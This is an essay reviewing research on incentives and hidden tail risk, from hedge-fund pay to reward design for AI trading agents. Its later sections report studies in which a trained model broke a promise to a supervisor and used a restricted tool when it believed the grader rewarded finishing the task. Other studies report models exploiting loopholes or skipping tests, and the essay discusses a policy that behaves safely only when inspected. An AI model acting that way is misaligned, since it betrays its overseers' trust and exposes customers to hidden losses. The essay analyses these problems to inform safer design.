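*The Relationship Between Hedge Fund Manager Compensation and Risk-Taking* (2024) summarises work by Andrews and Gadgil at the US Office of Financial Research, based on hedge funds' regulatory filings. Funds with either poor or good results at midyear became more volatile in the second half of the year. The poor performers borrowed more and changed their mix of assets, while the strong performers bet against market sentiment. The response to poor results was strongest in funds that let investors withdraw often or had only a few large investors,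 presumably because those funds' managers had the most to fear from withdrawals.

The filings reveal more than returns do because they show how managers increased risk. Borrowing can make a moderate market fall ruinous, so extra debt is a warning sign of tail risk. But the main outcome measured is still volatility, which can miss hidden tail risk.

### When future income matters more than the next bonus

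Managers seem to take less risk when more of their income depends on keeping the fund open. Yin and Zhang found that large funds reduced risk more than small ones as future management fees became more important. The large funds' returns moved less with those of other funds following the same strategy, and the rest of their volatility fell too. Neither measure would detect a carefully hidden tail risk.

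Mutual funds show a similar contrast between short-term and long-term income. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026) studied funds sold in Europe and offshore between 2001 and 2010, focusing on those that charged a performance fee for beating a market benchmark. On average, each extra dollar of returns brought such a fund 8.5 cents in performance fees and about 20 cents in expected fees over the following ten years.

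A stronger link between returns and the immediate performance fee led managers to stray further from their benchmarks. This effect nearly disappeared when they had a lot of future income at stake. For a typical fund with weak long-term incentives, a one-standard-deviation increase in the immediate incentive raised benchmark-adjusted volatility by 0.065 standard deviations. For a fund with strong long-term incentives, the increase was only 0.005. Even the larger effect is small, and both concern visible deviations from a benchmark, which a manager could keep small by selling insurance against a rare event.

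### The Norwegian bonus contracts

Most studies infer fund managers' incentives from the fees investors pay the firm, which can differ greatly from what the firm pays its managers. Bienz, Bonelli and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes, Risk Taking and Incentives*, obtained the actual bonus contracts of 37 managers at four Norwegian firms.

Regulation limits these managers' bonuses to three times their fixed salary. Their firms pay about half of each bonus immediately and put the rest in a "bonus bank", which pays out over the next three years. A manager can lose the deferred part after serious underperformance, but this rarely happens.

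Managers who could earn larger bonuses achieved better results with less visible risk. This seems to contradict the idea that bigger bonuses encourage gambling, but many of the contracts rewarded a high *information ratio*:

information ratio = (fund return − benchmark return) / tracking error.

*Tracking error* measures how much the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's return varies. A manager can therefore earn a larger bonus by keeping that gap steady as well as by increasing it. Investment mandates often limit tracking error too.

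Tail selling can also produce a high information ratio, for the same reason that Lo's put-selling fund had a high Sharpe ratio. The Norwegian managers mostly held publicly traded shares and bonds under restrictive mandates, so their good results probably didn't come from hidden sales of crash insurance. An agent free to trade options could earn the same bonus by selling such insurance and hiding the risk.

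Bienz and colleagues found that managers who had earned no bonus by midyear tried to catch up, but their returns and information ratios fell further. The study compared each manager's results over time, so differences in talent between managers don't explain the decline.

### What the financial crisis revealed

The crisis of 2007–2008 let researchers observe large losses that had been missing from earlier records. Colonnello and colleagues summarise several studies of it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely tied to shareholders' wealth did worse in the crisis. Those executives hadn't sold their shares beforehand, and many lost a great deal of their own money.

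This is some of the best evidence on whether the prospect of personal losses prevents disasters, because the disaster happened. It suggests that owning a large stake is not enough. The executives may have failed to see the danger or considered the gamble worthwhile. Bhagat and Bolton reject the first explanation and argue that incentives led managers to take excessive risks.

Kolasinski and Yang found that financial firms whose chief executives had more short-term incentives were more exposed to subprime mortgages and suffered more distress. These studies measure actual losses in a crash, but the firms chose their own pay schemes, and a firm with an appetite for risk might choose both short-term bonuses and subprime mortgages.

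### Why people respond as they do

In a model that Yin and Zhang describe, the prospect of future income can make even a risk-neutral manager careful, but only if he expects to keep the job and cares about income years from now. An AI agent might have no similar reason to protect an account unless its training or instructions give it one.

If higher fixed salaries did make European bankers less careful, it was because the bankers were risk-averse and the extra income protected them. Adding the same amount to every possible reward would not change a risk-neutral agent's choice of gamble unless the agent could lose that amount, for example by being replaced.

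Dismissal may also have disciplined bankers while the cap was in force. Colonnello and colleagues found that affected executives left their jobs more often after 2014, and that the increase came from chief executives at poorly performing banks. Most of those who left seem to have ended up in less attractive jobs. By dismissing an executive, a bank could therefore take away much more than one year's bonus, although a manager selling tail risk would normally look successful until the crash.

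Personal wealth gives people something to lose, but their attitude to losing it varies. The bank executives who held their shares through the crisis had a lot to lose, and their banks still failed to withstand it.

The laboratory participants also disliked doing arithmetic, which is why a smaller potential bonus could make them stop. Software doesn't get bored checking another 24 investments, so where computation is cheap, a cap might reduce an AI agent's effort less than a person's.

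## Budgets, shutdown and who bears the losses

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent $1,000 and lets it trade with borrowed money. Overnight losses leave the customer $4,000 in debt, and the broker closes the account. The agent's run ends there, so the worst result it can have is losing the $1,000, while the customer owes another $4,000. The agent therefore has limited liability, even though no contract sets a floor on its pay.

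### A model of an agent that can run out of money

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out how such an agent behaves if it plans perfectly. At each step it has a budget b, chooses an action and receives a reward R, which can be negative. The budget then changes to

new budget = b + max(−b, R).

A loss can wipe out the budget but can't push it below zero. Once the budget reaches zero, the agent can't act again or collect any more reward.

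The designer has told the agent only to maximise its total reward, which sounds risk-neutral. But the reward that reaches the agent is the *clipped reward*, max(−b, R). If it has a budget of 10 and loses 100, the loss counts as 10. The value of an action to the agent is therefore

average clipped reward now + average value of whatever budget is left afterwards.

Clipping the reward encourages the agent to take risks, because it limits the penalty for large losses but leaves the reward for large gains intact. The agent also has a reason to be cautious, because it loses all future rewards if its budget runs out.

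Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can give a vague, moderate or extremely detailed answer. The extremely detailed answer usually pleases the user but occasionally infuriates them.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average seen with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vague | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
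| Extreme | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one step left, the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the agent, and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The agent picks the extreme answer, although the moderate one would leave its principal 2.5 better off on average.

The extreme answer is a form of tail selling because it succeeds slightly more often than the moderate answer, but its rare failure is five times as bad. An agent that can lose only 10 has an incentive to make failures less frequent, but not to make them smaller.

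### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent chooses the action with the best true average whenever its budget could absorb the largest possible loss at every remaining step. A smaller budget is often enough. On the last step of the example, the agent prefers the moderate answer once its budget exceeds 50.

An agent with a small budget gambles when little time is left, because it has little future to protect. When it has a long time left, it takes the safest action available, even if that action earns very little. In the example, such an agent stops choosing the extreme answer when the horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

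The switch comes late because the risk of going broke does little to discourage tail selling here. With a budget of 10, one failure ends the run whether the agent gives the moderate or the extreme answer, and the extreme answer fails half as often as the moderate one. Only the vague answer is safer, but it earns so little that it is worthwhile only when the agent has a long future ahead.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a simpler game. The player starts with $1 and chooses a silver or gold coin in each of three rounds. Silver always pays $1, while gold wins or loses $10 with equal chance, and the game stops when the money runs out. Gold's wins and losses average to zero, but a player with $1 can lose only $1. Starting with gold leads to an average final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver.

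Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when allowed to think for as long as they needed. They chose silver when prompted to answer quickly, or when the game lasted ten rounds. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both the short and the long game.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer these answers as an illustration rather than a statistical result, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written calculation counted each loss to the player as the full $10, ignoring the limit. The same method would have favoured silver in the three-round game too, so the model's change of coin doesn't show that it took the longer future into account.

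In an ordinary brokerage account, clipping matters only if losses can exceed the budget. An account that holds shares bought with cash can't fall below zero, so the most the agent can lose is also the most the customer can lose. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood's agents can reach only money deposited in a separate account. The agents could trade only shares at first, but the company planned to add options and futures, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. A customer whose agent sells options or borrows from the broker can lose more than she deposited.

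An automatic stop can create the same gap on a smaller scale. Suppose the customer sets her $1,000 account to halt the agent after a 10% fall, which gives the agent an effective budget of $100. If the whole account is in one share and that share drops 40% overnight, before anyone can sell, the customer loses $400. An agent whose score stops at the limit would count a loss of only $100.

Shutting an agent down doesn't undo what it has already done. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release agent, says that disabling the agent prevents new instructions but leaves its submitted orders in place.

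### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

A designer who dislikes the extreme answer might raise the penalty for its failure from 100 to 1,000. An agent with a budget of 10 would still face a loss of 10, so it would make the same choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward a better alternative instead. They can guarantee that this will work only if some other action shares no possible outcome with the one the designer wants to prevent.

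The vague answer meets this condition because it always leaves the user neutral and the extreme answer never does. With one step left and a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the agent choose the vague answer. But that answer is worth only 1 to the principal, compared with 7 for the moderate answer. A bonus for satisfied users would make things worse, since the extreme answer satisfies them more often.

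Besides adding a bonus for a neutral user, the designer could discourage the extreme answer by counting the moderate answer's failure as a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 20. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the bonus the only way, but this change would also make the moderate answer worth 9.1 to the agent, just above the extreme answer's 9. For a trading agent, it would mean rewarding ordinary losses, which could easily encourage the agent to make them.

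The designer could also have the agent plan further ahead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra time it must look ahead before it switches to the safe action is roughly proportional to the value of its future divided by the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions. If the risky action fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, the extra time needed is about five times as long, so this remedy is weakest against the rarest disasters.

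All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds and learns only from rewards that count losses up to its budget. A developer who controls training could make the reward reflect the whole loss, including the part the budget didn't cover.

### What the platforms' terms say

Platforms that offered trading agents to the public in 2026 left customers to bear any losses. Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the user's own, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns users that they could lose their entire investment and disclaims responsibility for losses caused by the agent's decisions.

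The table summarises the terms that Finder collected.

| Platform | What the customer is responsible for | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades | Separately funded account |
| Public | Judging whether a strategy suits her and checking the instructions | She approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The final decision on every trade | She sets the rules and can test them on past data |
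| Coinbase for Agents | All of her trading activity | Separate sub-account with limits on capital and trade size |
| Webull | Checking orders and monitoring positions | No separate sub-account described |

Coinbase also has a registered investment adviser, which as a fiduciary must put clients' interests first. Customers remain fully responsible for their trading there too, though they have to approve each action.

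Ordinary investor protection doesn't cover these losses. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation pays US customers up to $500,000 each if their broker fails and assets go missing. It doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, who is accountable when a third party's agent makes the decision. Finder knew of no public reply when it published its review.

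As is normal for investments, the terms leave investors to bear their own losses. But they also leave the companies that shape an agent's behaviour with little to lose when it does badly. In the employee test, Robinhood supplied the tools and account, while Anthropic supplied the language model. Under Robinhood's agreement, a dissatisfied tester's only remedy is to stop using the agent, unless her ordinary customer agreement gives her another.

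### When the party at fault can't pay

Making the agent itself liable would change nothing, because it has no money of its own. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, after parties that can't pay the damages a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, just as the agent with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The person therefore takes too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

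The legal rule can make a difference. Suppose he could spend $1,300 on precautions that reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. They would prevent $4,000 of harm on average.

If he has to pay for every accident he causes, the precautions save him only 4% of $30,000, or $1,200, so he skips them. If he has to pay only when he was careless, the precautions free him from liability and save him 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he takes them. Shavell shows that this *negligence rule* works at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, though it also fails if he owns too little.

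A negligence rule for trading agents would work only if courts could recognise careless trading. That could be difficult when an agent builds a dangerous position from a series of ordinary share trades, as Lo's second fund did. The defendant would also have to be a person or company with money to lose.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. If a man with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, 70% of the premium would cover harm he could not have paid for himself. Shavell finds that a risk-neutral person in his position would buy no coverage.

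The law could make insurance compulsory. The premium would then reflect the average harm, which would discourage people from taking up activities that do more harm than good. But an insurer that can't see how careful a customer is can't reward him for it. A fully insured customer then takes no care, whereas an uninsured one would at least try to protect his $30,000.

Requiring a minimum level of wealth has a different drawback, which is that it can exclude useful firms. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that causes $100,000 of harm on average but could cause several million. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some firms that would willingly pay the average cost. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again finds this problem, and finds that insurance makes firms less careful when insurers can't observe their level of care.

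Shavell also considers extending liability to someone who has money and some control over the party at fault, as the law already does with employers. For a trading agent, that could be the company that trained the model or the one that connected it to the market.

### Escrow, insurance and collateral for agents

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of payments and guarantees called the Agentic Risk Standard. The customer places the agent's fee in *escrow*, where a third party holds it until someone has checked the work. This protects the fee but not the money the agent has to handle before anyone can check the result.

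For that money, the standard adds an *underwriter*, which charges a premium and promises to repay certain losses up to a limit. The underwriter can require collateral from the company that provides the agent. In one example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. She pays a $2 fee and a 20-cent premium, and the company posts $1 in collateral. If the company refuses, she can go ahead only if she accepts the whole risk.

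The contract must define in advance which failures the underwriter covers. Sending money to the wrong account is easy to define as a failure. A loss on a put option that the customer allowed the agent to sell is harder to classify, because the agent may have followed its instructions exactly and still lost money when the market crashed.

Hua and colleagues tested the system in a simulation of 5,000 transactions, each with its own chance of failure, averaging 15%. They set the premium at

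chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading),

where the loading is the underwriter's markup. With no markup and an underwriter that knew the true risks, customers chose coverage in 45% of transactions, and their losses fell by 61%. That figure leaves out the premiums they paid.

The underwriter lost 1,412 in that simulation, which Hua and colleagues attribute to premiums too low to cover the largest losses. But with no markup on the premium, the underwriter's expected profit in their model is zero, so a single run could have ended in a profit or a loss. With a 10% markup, it made a profit of 3,419. Doubling the premium cut the share of customers choosing coverage to 13% and the reduction in losses to 24%.

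An underwriter that overlooks risk does far more damage. When it missed every warning sign, it estimated the risk at zero and charged nothing, so 82% of customers chose coverage. It ended with a net loss of 67,483. An underwriter that judged a tail-selling agent by its steady returns could make the same mistake. It would also be a tail seller, collecting small premiums until a crash left it unable to pay.

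Customers in the simulation judge each agent by 100 past transactions. If an agent has a 1% chance of failure per transaction, 37% of these 100-transaction records will show no failures.

The simulation can't test whether collateral makes an agent behave better, because it fixes each agent's chance of failure in advance. Across the markups Hua and colleagues tried, failures fell by 12% to 23%, because some companies refused to post collateral and some of those transactions didn't go ahead. A company's willingness to post collateral depended only on how much the underwriter demanded, not on what the company knew about its own agent. Hua and colleagues list strategic behaviour among the problems that still need work.

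### How much collateral, and whose money

The earlier $100 fund shows how much collateral it takes to change an agent's choice. Honest research succeeds half the time and tail selling 95% of the time, and each success pays the agent $2. Suppose someone posts collateral of C dollars and forfeits it after a crash, and the agent counts that loss as its own. Its average pay is

- 0.5 × $2 = $1 for honest work
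- 0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × C = $1.90 − 0.05 × C for tail selling.

Honest work and tail selling pay the same on average when C is $18, the penalty given earlier, and a larger penalty makes honest work the better choice. With a cap of $1, honest work pays an average of 50 cents and tail selling pays 95 cents − 0.05 × C, so the two are equal when C is $9.

The cap halves both the collateral and the pay for honest work, so the collateral is still 18 times what the agent can expect to earn honestly. If the money sits idle and could have earned 5% elsewhere, an $18 deposit costs 90 cents a year to earn an average of $1, and a $9 deposit costs 45 cents to earn an average of 50 cents. Holding the collateral in bonds that pay interest to its owner would remove most of this cost.

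Rarer crashes require a larger deposit. If the crash had a 1% chance and the agent earned the same bonus the rest of the time, the deposit would have to be $98 without a cap and $49 with one. The deposit must also be larger if the agent has no honest way to earn a bonus. With the original 5% chance of a crash, it would have to be $38 without a cap, or $19 with one, to make tail selling no better than doing nothing.

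These calculations assume that losing the collateral matters to whoever controls the agent's behaviour. If the customer supplies the $18, she has only set aside more of her own money. Putting the deposit in the agent's wallet helps only if the agent's training or instructions lead it to protect the money.

The company that trains or configures the agent is a better source, since it can inspect the agent's positions, restrict its trades or retrain it. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) warns that moral hazard could arise even if a company merely trains its agent to maximise the company's profit. For example, when customers pay by the amount of text, the agent has a reason to write needlessly long answers.

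Training the agent to maximize the company's profit could also make collateral effective, as long as forfeited deposits are subtracted from that profit. If the company instead rewards the agent for the fees it brings in, a crash costs the company $18 but doesn't change the agent's reward. The company would still have a reason to prevent the next crash, unless an insurer covers its lost deposits at a premium that doesn't depend on what the agent trades.

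## How training and selection turn rewards into risk-taking

When a company subtracts forfeited deposits from an agent's training reward, the effect on the agent's attitude to risk depends on how training with that reward changes the agent. The attitude to risk also depends on which of several trained agents the company or its customers choose to keep.

### What a reward does to a policy

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each action:

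new θ = θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy assigned to action a, R is the reward, b is the average reward used as a baseline, and η sets the step size. The term ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Trades with above-average rewards become more likely in similar situations, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. The formula works whether or not the policy represents the reward or has a goal of obtaining it.

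Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems usually won't pursue reward for its own sake. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the AI to the bin, which was mostly its handling of trash. If the AI later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened thoughts about it.

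Turner argues that selecting policies that collect a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce policies that have reward as their goal. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence on the policy with the highest reward, but he points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where no agent can try everything.

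Turner's argument covers algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as the formula above does. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest expected score is a fairly good example. Turner also left open what happens when training starts from a language model, which has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards.

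Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested that case on partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task.

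A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model tailor its behavior to its grader's preferences. It doesn't quite refute Turner, who defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the promise test, the grader supposedly preferred that the model finish the task, so the model didn't have to choose between the two. One transcript comes closer to refuting him. A user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after finding a stray block of data in which a grader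 rewarded even numbers. But Højmark and colleagues picked their transcripts by hand, and their measure also counts models that please the grader only as a means to something else.

A policy can also cheat without reasoning about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests.

Either mechanism leads to hidden risk, but each needs a different test. A policy that has simply learned to sell puts will do so whether or not anyone is inspecting its trades, so a realistic simulation should expose it. A policy that has learned to satisfy its grader might hold safe positions whenever it believes they are being inspected, and sell puts when it believes that only monthly returns count. To detect this, testers need to change what the policy believes about its evaluation, as Højmark and colleagues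 did.

### Losses that training never showed

Suppose a strategy earns $1 in an ordinary training episode and loses $2,000 in one episode out of 1,000. On average it loses about $1 per episode. If the policy trains on 500 episodes, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them contains the loss. In that case the strategy has earned $1 every time, and the algorithm strengthens it as it would any reliable source of profit. The developer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

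Training for longer on the same history doesn't help. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) describes a trading policy that goes through data from 2013 to 2018 thirty times. That amounts to about 180 years of training on the same six years of history, which include neither the crash of 2008 nor that of March 2020.

Even when the training data includes a crash, it may change the policy only a little. Many trading policies are trained with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each round of training can move the policy. One round that includes a crash may not undo what the policy learned over hundreds of profitable rounds.

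None of this requires an intention to deceive, and there is some experimental evidence that policies find harmful strategies just by following profit. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) trained an agent that had to start and finish each trial with no shares, so it could profit only from the way its own trades moved the price. Without being told how the simulated market worked, the agent discovered manipulative strategies that made money on average. This worked even with a fairly small training set, provided that volatility wasn't too large. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly reports that language models often learned to exploit the loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to.

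Rewarding something other than profit can also teach a policy to accept rare losses. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training a language model to predict markets more accurately made its trading worse. The most accurate agent lost 14.8%. This can happen when a policy buys contracts because they will probably pay, even if they are overpriced. If a contract costs 95 cents and has a 90% chance of paying $1, a policy that predicts it will pay is right nine times out of ten but loses 5 cents on average by buying it.

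The best remedy is probably to train the policy on more crashes than history contains. A developer could simulate the $2,000 loss in one episode out of 20 instead of one out of 1,000, and multiply the reward in those episodes by 0.02 (and in the others by about 1.05) to keep the average reward correct. The chance of 500 episodes without a crash would then be negligible. But the developer has to know roughly what the crash will look like and which positions will lose money, and an agent that can trade anything may find a risk that nobody thought to simulate.

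### What the usual trading rewards measure

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) compares seven earlier studies of trading policies, all of which reduce the reward to a single number, usually profit or return. The table shows how four possible rewards score the earlier $100 fund's strategies, which all earn $5 on average. The last row shows tail selling in a training sample that happens to contain no crash.

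| Strategy | Profit | Log return | Average of the worst 10% | Profit clipped at ±$10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | $5 | 0.049 | $5 | $5 |
| Variable honest work | $5 | 0.048 | $0 | $5 |
| Long shot | $5 | 0.021 | −$5 | −$3.50 |
| Tail selling | $5 | −0.025 | −$40 | $9 |
| Tail selling, no crash seen | $10 | 0.095 | $10 | $10 |

**Profit** as the reward makes the policy risk-neutral at best. It scores all four strategies as equally good, so the policy will settle on whichever did best in its sample. *Trade-R1* (2026) warns that training a language model on realised profit alone can encourage it to exploit volatility rather than learn sound reasoning, and proposes checking the reasoning as well. Such a check could help against tail selling, because a written argument for selling puts that never mentions a crash is suspicious even in a month when the trade made money.

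**Log return** is the logarithm of the account's value at the end of a period divided by its value at the start. It is concave, so a 90% loss lowers the reward far more than nine gains of 10% raise it, and tail selling scores worse than leaving the money in cash. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) uses this reward in one of its three simulated markets.

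**The Sharpe ratio** needs a whole record of returns, so Abbade and Costa use a version called the *differential Sharpe ratio* to score one day at a time:

reward = z − ½ · S · z²

Here z is the day's return minus its recent average, divided by its recent standard deviation, and S is the Sharpe ratio up to the day before. A seller of crash insurance scores well on this measure for the same reason Lo's imaginary fund had twice the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500.

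The formula is also insensitive to the size of very large losses. Abbade and Costa include the day's own return in the standard deviation, so a huge loss also increases the number it is divided by. Suppose the policy has earned 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, and the formula looks back about 100 days. A loss of 5% then gives a reward of about −5.6, a loss of 30% gives −14.1, and a loss three times as large, 90%, gives only −15.0.

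Abbade and Costa also subtract a penalty for **drawdown**, the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. They square each day's increase in the drawdown, so a 30% fall in one day is penalized thirty times as much as thirty daily falls of one percentage point. With enough weight, the penalty restores the difference in reward between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Other versions of the penalty treat honest losses more harshly. The policy trained on data from 2013 to 2018 has the reward

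λ · (change in wealth / starting wealth) − α · (drawdown)²,

with λ at 0.0001 and α at 0.1. It pays the penalty on every day that it spends below its peak. Taken literally, these numbers make one day at 10% below the peak cost as much as a profit of ten times the starting capital would earn. An honest investor will spend many days below her peak. A tail seller spends almost none there until the crash, so a strong drawdown penalty can push a policy towards tail selling if training contains no crash. The penalty also adds up over time, and 81 days at 10% below the peak cost as much as one day at 90% below it. If ruin ends the training episode, the policy pays for only that one day.

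*PPO-HRAP* (2026) raises the drawdown penalty when the VIX, a measure of the volatility implied by option prices, is unusually high, and returns it to its base level when markets are calm. This seems sensible for a policy that holds shares, but a policy that sells crash insurance builds up its position in calm markets. The design also limits how much a spike in the VIX can raise the penalty.

A reward that combines several measures can still favour hidden risk. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) adds together return, a penalty for downside volatility, and two terms that divide returns by β, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. One of those terms is 252μ/β, where μ is the average daily return and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. A policy that earns 10% a year with a β of 1 scores 0.1 on this term. If it earned the same 10% by selling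 puts with strikes far below the market, its measured β might be 0.1, which would raise its score to 1, and its downside volatility would be close to zero. Selling puts would then score at least as well on every part of the reward, until the market fell far enough to reveal the exposure.

Saidd's reward has eleven components, including a bonus for holding profitable positions and penalties for drawdown, heavy borrowing and forced liquidation. In his tests, adding penalties did not consistently improve results. The full version earned 57% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.765, but he measured this on the same data he used for training, so the result provides little evidence about losses that the data didn't contain.

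### Training on the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10% in the table. Ordinary value-at-risk marks only where that fraction begins, so a policy could have arbitrarily large losses beyond that point without worsening its score. CVaR includes those losses, which is why tail selling scores −$40.

A policy can still get a good score if its sampled episodes don't include a crash. For example, a strategy might earn $1 per episode, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000 instead. The true average of its worst 5% of episodes is about −$39. But in a sample of 500, the worst 5% is only 25 episodes, and 61% of the time all of them show a gain of $1.

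*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have used CVaR to train language models. For each prompt x, the model produces responses Y, and the objective is

average over prompts of CVaR(G(x, Y)),

where G is the reward. This makes the model avoid its own worst responses to a given prompt. A trading agent's greatest danger usually lies in the market, because the same order can make money this month and ruin the account the next. If each prompt is one historical month, then the crash is a bad prompt rather than a bad response, and the formula takes a plain average over prompts. An agent trained in this way could always give the same answer, "sell puts", and its CVaR within each month would equal its ordinary reward. To make the agent cautious about crashes, the developer would have to take the worst cases over market outcomes too.

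Some developers deliberately train in the opposite direction. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with an objective based on exponential utility, whose usual form is

(1/β) · log(average of e^(βr)).

Here r is the reward and β now controls how the objective treats risk. When β is near zero, the objective is close to the average reward. A large negative β focuses training on the worst response, and a large positive β focuses it on the best. For an even chance of 0 or 1, the objective is 0.28 when β is −2 and 0.72 when β is 2. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 gives 0.5 in both cases. The paper uses a positive β because a model that tries unusual answers is more likely to discover a good one.

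This is the training equivalent of convex pay. It makes sense for problems that the model can attempt many times, where one brilliant answer makes up for a hundred failures. It is an open question whether the risk-taking carries over when the same model later manages money. A customer choosing a model can't easily find out whether its developer trained it this way.

### Clipping gains and losses

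Very large rewards can make training unstable, so developers often *clip* them, which means replacing anything above an upper limit with that limit and anything below a lower limit with the lower one. Saidd does this after adding up his eleven components:

R = clip(raw reward, r_min, r_max)

The upper limit works like a cap on pay, and the lower limit works like limited liability or the small budget in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model. When both limits are $10, as in the last column of the table, the long shot's average reward falls from $5 to −$3.50. Tail selling's rises from $5 to $9 because only $10 of the $90 crash loss counts. In this example, any lower limit that leaves out part of the crash loss makes tail selling the best strategy, however many crashes the training data contain.

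A training reward needs no floor, which is one of its few advantages over a human manager's pay, and a lower limit removes that advantage. If stability requires limits, clipping only the gains would be safer. With an upper limit of $5 and no lower limit, the safe strategy scores $5, variable honest work scores $2.50, and tail selling scores 25 cents. The developer could also divide all rewards by the same constant, which makes them smaller but keeps a $90 loss nine times as bad as a $10 loss.

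Clipping can also weaken a penalty that the developer added. Saidd gives forced liquidation a weight of 2, the largest in his reward. If the penalty were −2 and the lower limit −1, the policy would receive −1 for being liquidated, however much money it lost. Saidd acknowledges that clipping compresses large rewards. His program records the reward before and after clipping at every step. Other developers should do the same so they can check whether the steps that hit the limit had the worst losses.

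### Choosing the best record

Developers usually train many versions of a policy and keep the one with the best results. Suppose a developer trains ten policies, each on its own sample of 500 episodes, and each policy tries the strategy that usually earns $1 in every episode. The chance that at least one of the ten samples contains no crash is 99.99%. A policy trained on a sample without a crash will have the best record if nothing else earns as much, so the developer will almost certainly choose a policy that has learned to sell tails.

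Abbade and Costa used an automatic search to choose their policies' settings, including the weight of the drawdown penalty. The search selected for the highest Sharpe ratio on data outside the training period. They report that the chosen settings sometimes increased drawdowns while improving the Sharpe ratio. A developer may therefore add a penalty against large losses and then let the search weaken it, because the search maximizes the Sharpe ratio, which hidden tail risk improves.

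Selection is a form of convex reward. It copies the policies that meet the cutoff and discards the rest, whether they missed by a dollar or lost everything. Capping each agent's bonus doesn't change this, because selection is a separate reward.

The kind of gamble that gets selected depends on how the owner chooses among agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each manage a fund that is reset to $100 every year, with 250 agents using each of the four strategies.

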